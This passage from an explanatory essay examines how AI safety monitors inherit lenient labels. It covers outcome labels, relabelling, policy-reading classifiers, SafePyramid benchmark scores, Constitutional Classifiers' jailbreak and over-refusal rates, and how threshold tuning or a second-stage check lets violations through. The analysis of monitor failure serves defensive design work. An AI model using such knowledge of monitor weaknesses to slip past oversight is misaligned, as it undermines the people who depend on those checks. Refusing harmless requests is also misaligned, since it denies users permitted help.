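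They then used the experts' decisions as labels where the experts agreed, and later outcomes everywhere else. They tested this on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts, who decided which patients needed priority. A model trained only on whether patients were later admitted to hospital had an AUROC of 0.796. Adding the experts' agreed decisions raised it to about 0.86, even though models trained on the experts' decisions alone scored between 0.43 and 0.55.

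Bias shared by all the experts did little damage unless they turned away every woman, in which case the method's score fell to 0.602. When they all turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, it still scored 0.807, compared with 0.795 for outcomes alone.

The difference arises because the method accepts a decision as agreed only if the model can predict it with at least 95% confidence. An 80% bias leaves too much disagreement to meet this threshold, while a complete bias looks like perfect expertise. This is a problem for correcting leniency, because the method doesn't accept a lenient norm while it is still spreading but does once everyone has accepted it. The reviewers in the transfer example approved 90% of all supplier transfers, so the method would not yet accept their approvals as agreed. If that figure rose above 95%, it would label the remaining violations "acceptable" with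 confidence.

A company worried about leniency could also use the method in one direction only, accepting its reviewers' agreement that a case is a violation but not their agreement that a case is acceptable. It would lose some correct approvals, but it would no longer mistake shared leniency for expertise.

### Labels from outcomes and from the rule

Later outcomes don't depend on a reviewer's opinion, but they often measure something narrower than the rule. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this outcome did not fully capture some cases that staff treated as high-risk, which makes sense because many children at risk need help but not removal. A monitor trained on removals alone would count those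 cases as false alarms.

When a rule is meant to prevent rare accidents, labelling cases by their outcomes can reproduce the tolerance that an organisation is trying to correct. Nearly every unencrypted transfer to a supplier ends without a leak, so outcome labels would mark nearly all of them "acceptable". NASA likewise took each shuttle's safe return as evidence that the risk was acceptable. Outcome labels work best where most violations cause visible harm that someone reports, as with card fraud, but even there they arrive late.

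The most direct way to address leniency is to have people judge old cases again by the written rule and replace the wrong labels. This assumes that the rule is clear, that the record contains the facts needed to apply it, and that the new judges are stricter than the old ones only where they should be.

Relabelling is also slow. At two minutes a case, 50,000 cases would take more than 1,600 hours, so most organisations will relabel only a sample. The effect depends heavily on how they use it. In the earlier example, supplier transfers scored 0.10 on the old labels and would score 0.80 on correct ones. If the company corrects some of the 400 transfers and keeps the old labels on the rest, it must correct about 229 before the score passes 0.5. If it discards all the old labels for these transfers and gives 50 relabelled ones eight times the weight, the score should be close to 0.80 immediately.

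### Monitors that read the rule

A company could also give the monitor the rule itself instead of training it on old approvals. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two language models that work this way. A developer supplies a written policy along with the content to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model or collecting enough new labels to outweigh the old ones.

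A model can read a rule and still misapply it. On an internal OpenAI test that required the right answer under several policies at once, the larger of the company's open-weight safety models scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better.

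More recently, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with policies of about 16 to 33 rules, and counted an answer as correct only if it named exactly the rules that the conversation broke. The test has three levels. In the simplest, each rule stands alone. The next adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrites the whole policy in invented terms that the model has to learn from the text.

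| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models would do at a job that only requires deciding whether to flag or pass a conversation. Conversations broke about six rules on average, and getting a single rule wrong made the whole answer count as wrong. At the simplest level, only 10% of the rules marked as broken by GPT-5.5 or the answer key were marked by just one of them. The key came from majority votes among AI models, so some of the disagreements may be mistakes in the key.

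The smaller model's jump from 2.0% to 42.3% is the most useful result for anyone building a monitor. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that affected it, most of the difficulty with exceptions disappeared. This takes more computing, but a company with twenty rules can probably run twenty short queries about a suspicious transfer.

The errors with exceptions can make a monitor lenient even if its reviewers were not. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception after seeing one phrase that resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception did not apply. A monitor might similarly pass an unencrypted file because a message mentions the security team, when the rule requires the team's permission. Comparing the monitor's errors with the reviewers' misses would show whether it inherited them.

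### Monitors trained on examples written from rules

Anthropic uses written rules at an earlier stage. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes monitors that block requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote a "constitution" of what its models may and may not help with, used it to generate artificial examples, and trained classifiers on those, so the labels do not come from records of past approvals.

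The first version cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but it also made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. The newer version refuses 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, people made 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious weakness. This is good evidence that a monitor doesn't need to learn from approvals to be strict while rarely refusing harmless requests. However, the boundary of a weapons rule is probably easier to write down than that of a harassment policy, which depends heavily on context.

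### How leniency can return

A written rule keeps old approvals out of the labels, but people still decide what the rule covers, which examples illustrate it and how suspicious a case must be before the monitor flags it.

The policy text is the easiest place for leniency to enter. *SingGuard* (2026) describes another monitor that reads its policy. This monitor may label a risk "safe" if the policy doesn't cover it, so leaving a risk out works like approving it. Such omissions could also spread, since developers can now copy ready-made policies such as those in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

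Policy edits can also add up. OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. This is sensible if the evidence shows that a rule was too broad. But if the evidence consists mainly of complaints about blocked requests, each edit will tend to loosen the rule, and a series of small, reasonable exceptions could take a policy far from where it began. Because the changes are visible, a company can run the old and new texts on its fixed test set and require someone with authority over the rule to approve every violation that the new text would let through.

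Human judgements can also re-enter through the training examples. OpenAI first trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching correct judgements from human experts. If those experts shared a lenient reading of one policy, the model could learn to read other policies as leniently. Artificial examples avoid this route, but they reflect the standard of harm used by the model that writes them, and they may leave out kinds of violation that neither the model nor the constitution's writers anticipated.

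Threshold tuning is harder to notice because it changes neither the rule nor the labels. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several classifiers to flag 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. This allows a fair comparison between systems and protects users from needless refusals. But a threshold chosen this way reflects how many interruptions a company will accept, much as U.S. Bank's alert limits reflected the size of its staff. If violations later become more common or harder to recognise, the same threshold will let more of them through.

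Cunningham and colleagues instead tuned the first stage of one system to flag the vast majority of attacks that testers had already found. This guards against leniency toward known attacks but doesn't guarantee that the system will catch new ones. An organisation that tunes a threshold to limit false alarms should therefore also report the share of violations the monitor catches at that threshold, measured on cases not used for tuning.

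### When stricter monitoring catches less

A corrected monitor usually flags more cases, which someone has to review. Suppose a company handles 50,000 cases a year, of which 1,000 are violations. Its monitor flags 600 of the violations and 490 (1%) of the acceptable cases, for a total of 1,090 flags. Of the 600 flagged violations, reviewers with a tolerance of 0.2 stop 480.

The company then lowers the threshold, so that the monitor flags 900 violations and 10% of the acceptable cases. Reviewers now have 5,800 flags to check, of which 16% are correct, down from 55%. If their tolerance stays at 0.2, they will stop 720 violations. If the extra work raises it to 0.5, they will stop 450, fewer than before the correction. The lower threshold stops more violations than the old one only if tolerance stays below about 0.47.

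It is uncertain whether tolerance would rise that far, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, which can't show how one person responds to a growing workload. A company can test this by lowering the threshold for a random subset of its reviewers and planting the same violations in their queues and in the other reviewers' queues.

A company can also make room for the new flags by removing useless ones. At the Mayo Clinic, repairing the badly designed alerts might spare staff many interruptions, although the study did not measure this. The panel linked four of the eight alerts in its published review to regulatory requirements, so the hospital may have to keep those. A company should make such repairs before it lowers a threshold, since reviewers who already dismiss 99% of one kind of alert are unlikely to welcome more.

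Another option is to put a second automated check between the monitor and the human reviewers. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a lightweight classifier examines every conversation and sends about 10% to a more accurate classifier, which makes the final decision. The first classifier can flag conversations on weak evidence because its false alarms use computing time rather than a reviewer's attention. But the second check can also clear real violations, as Claude Code's second stage did, so random audits need to include the cases it cleared.
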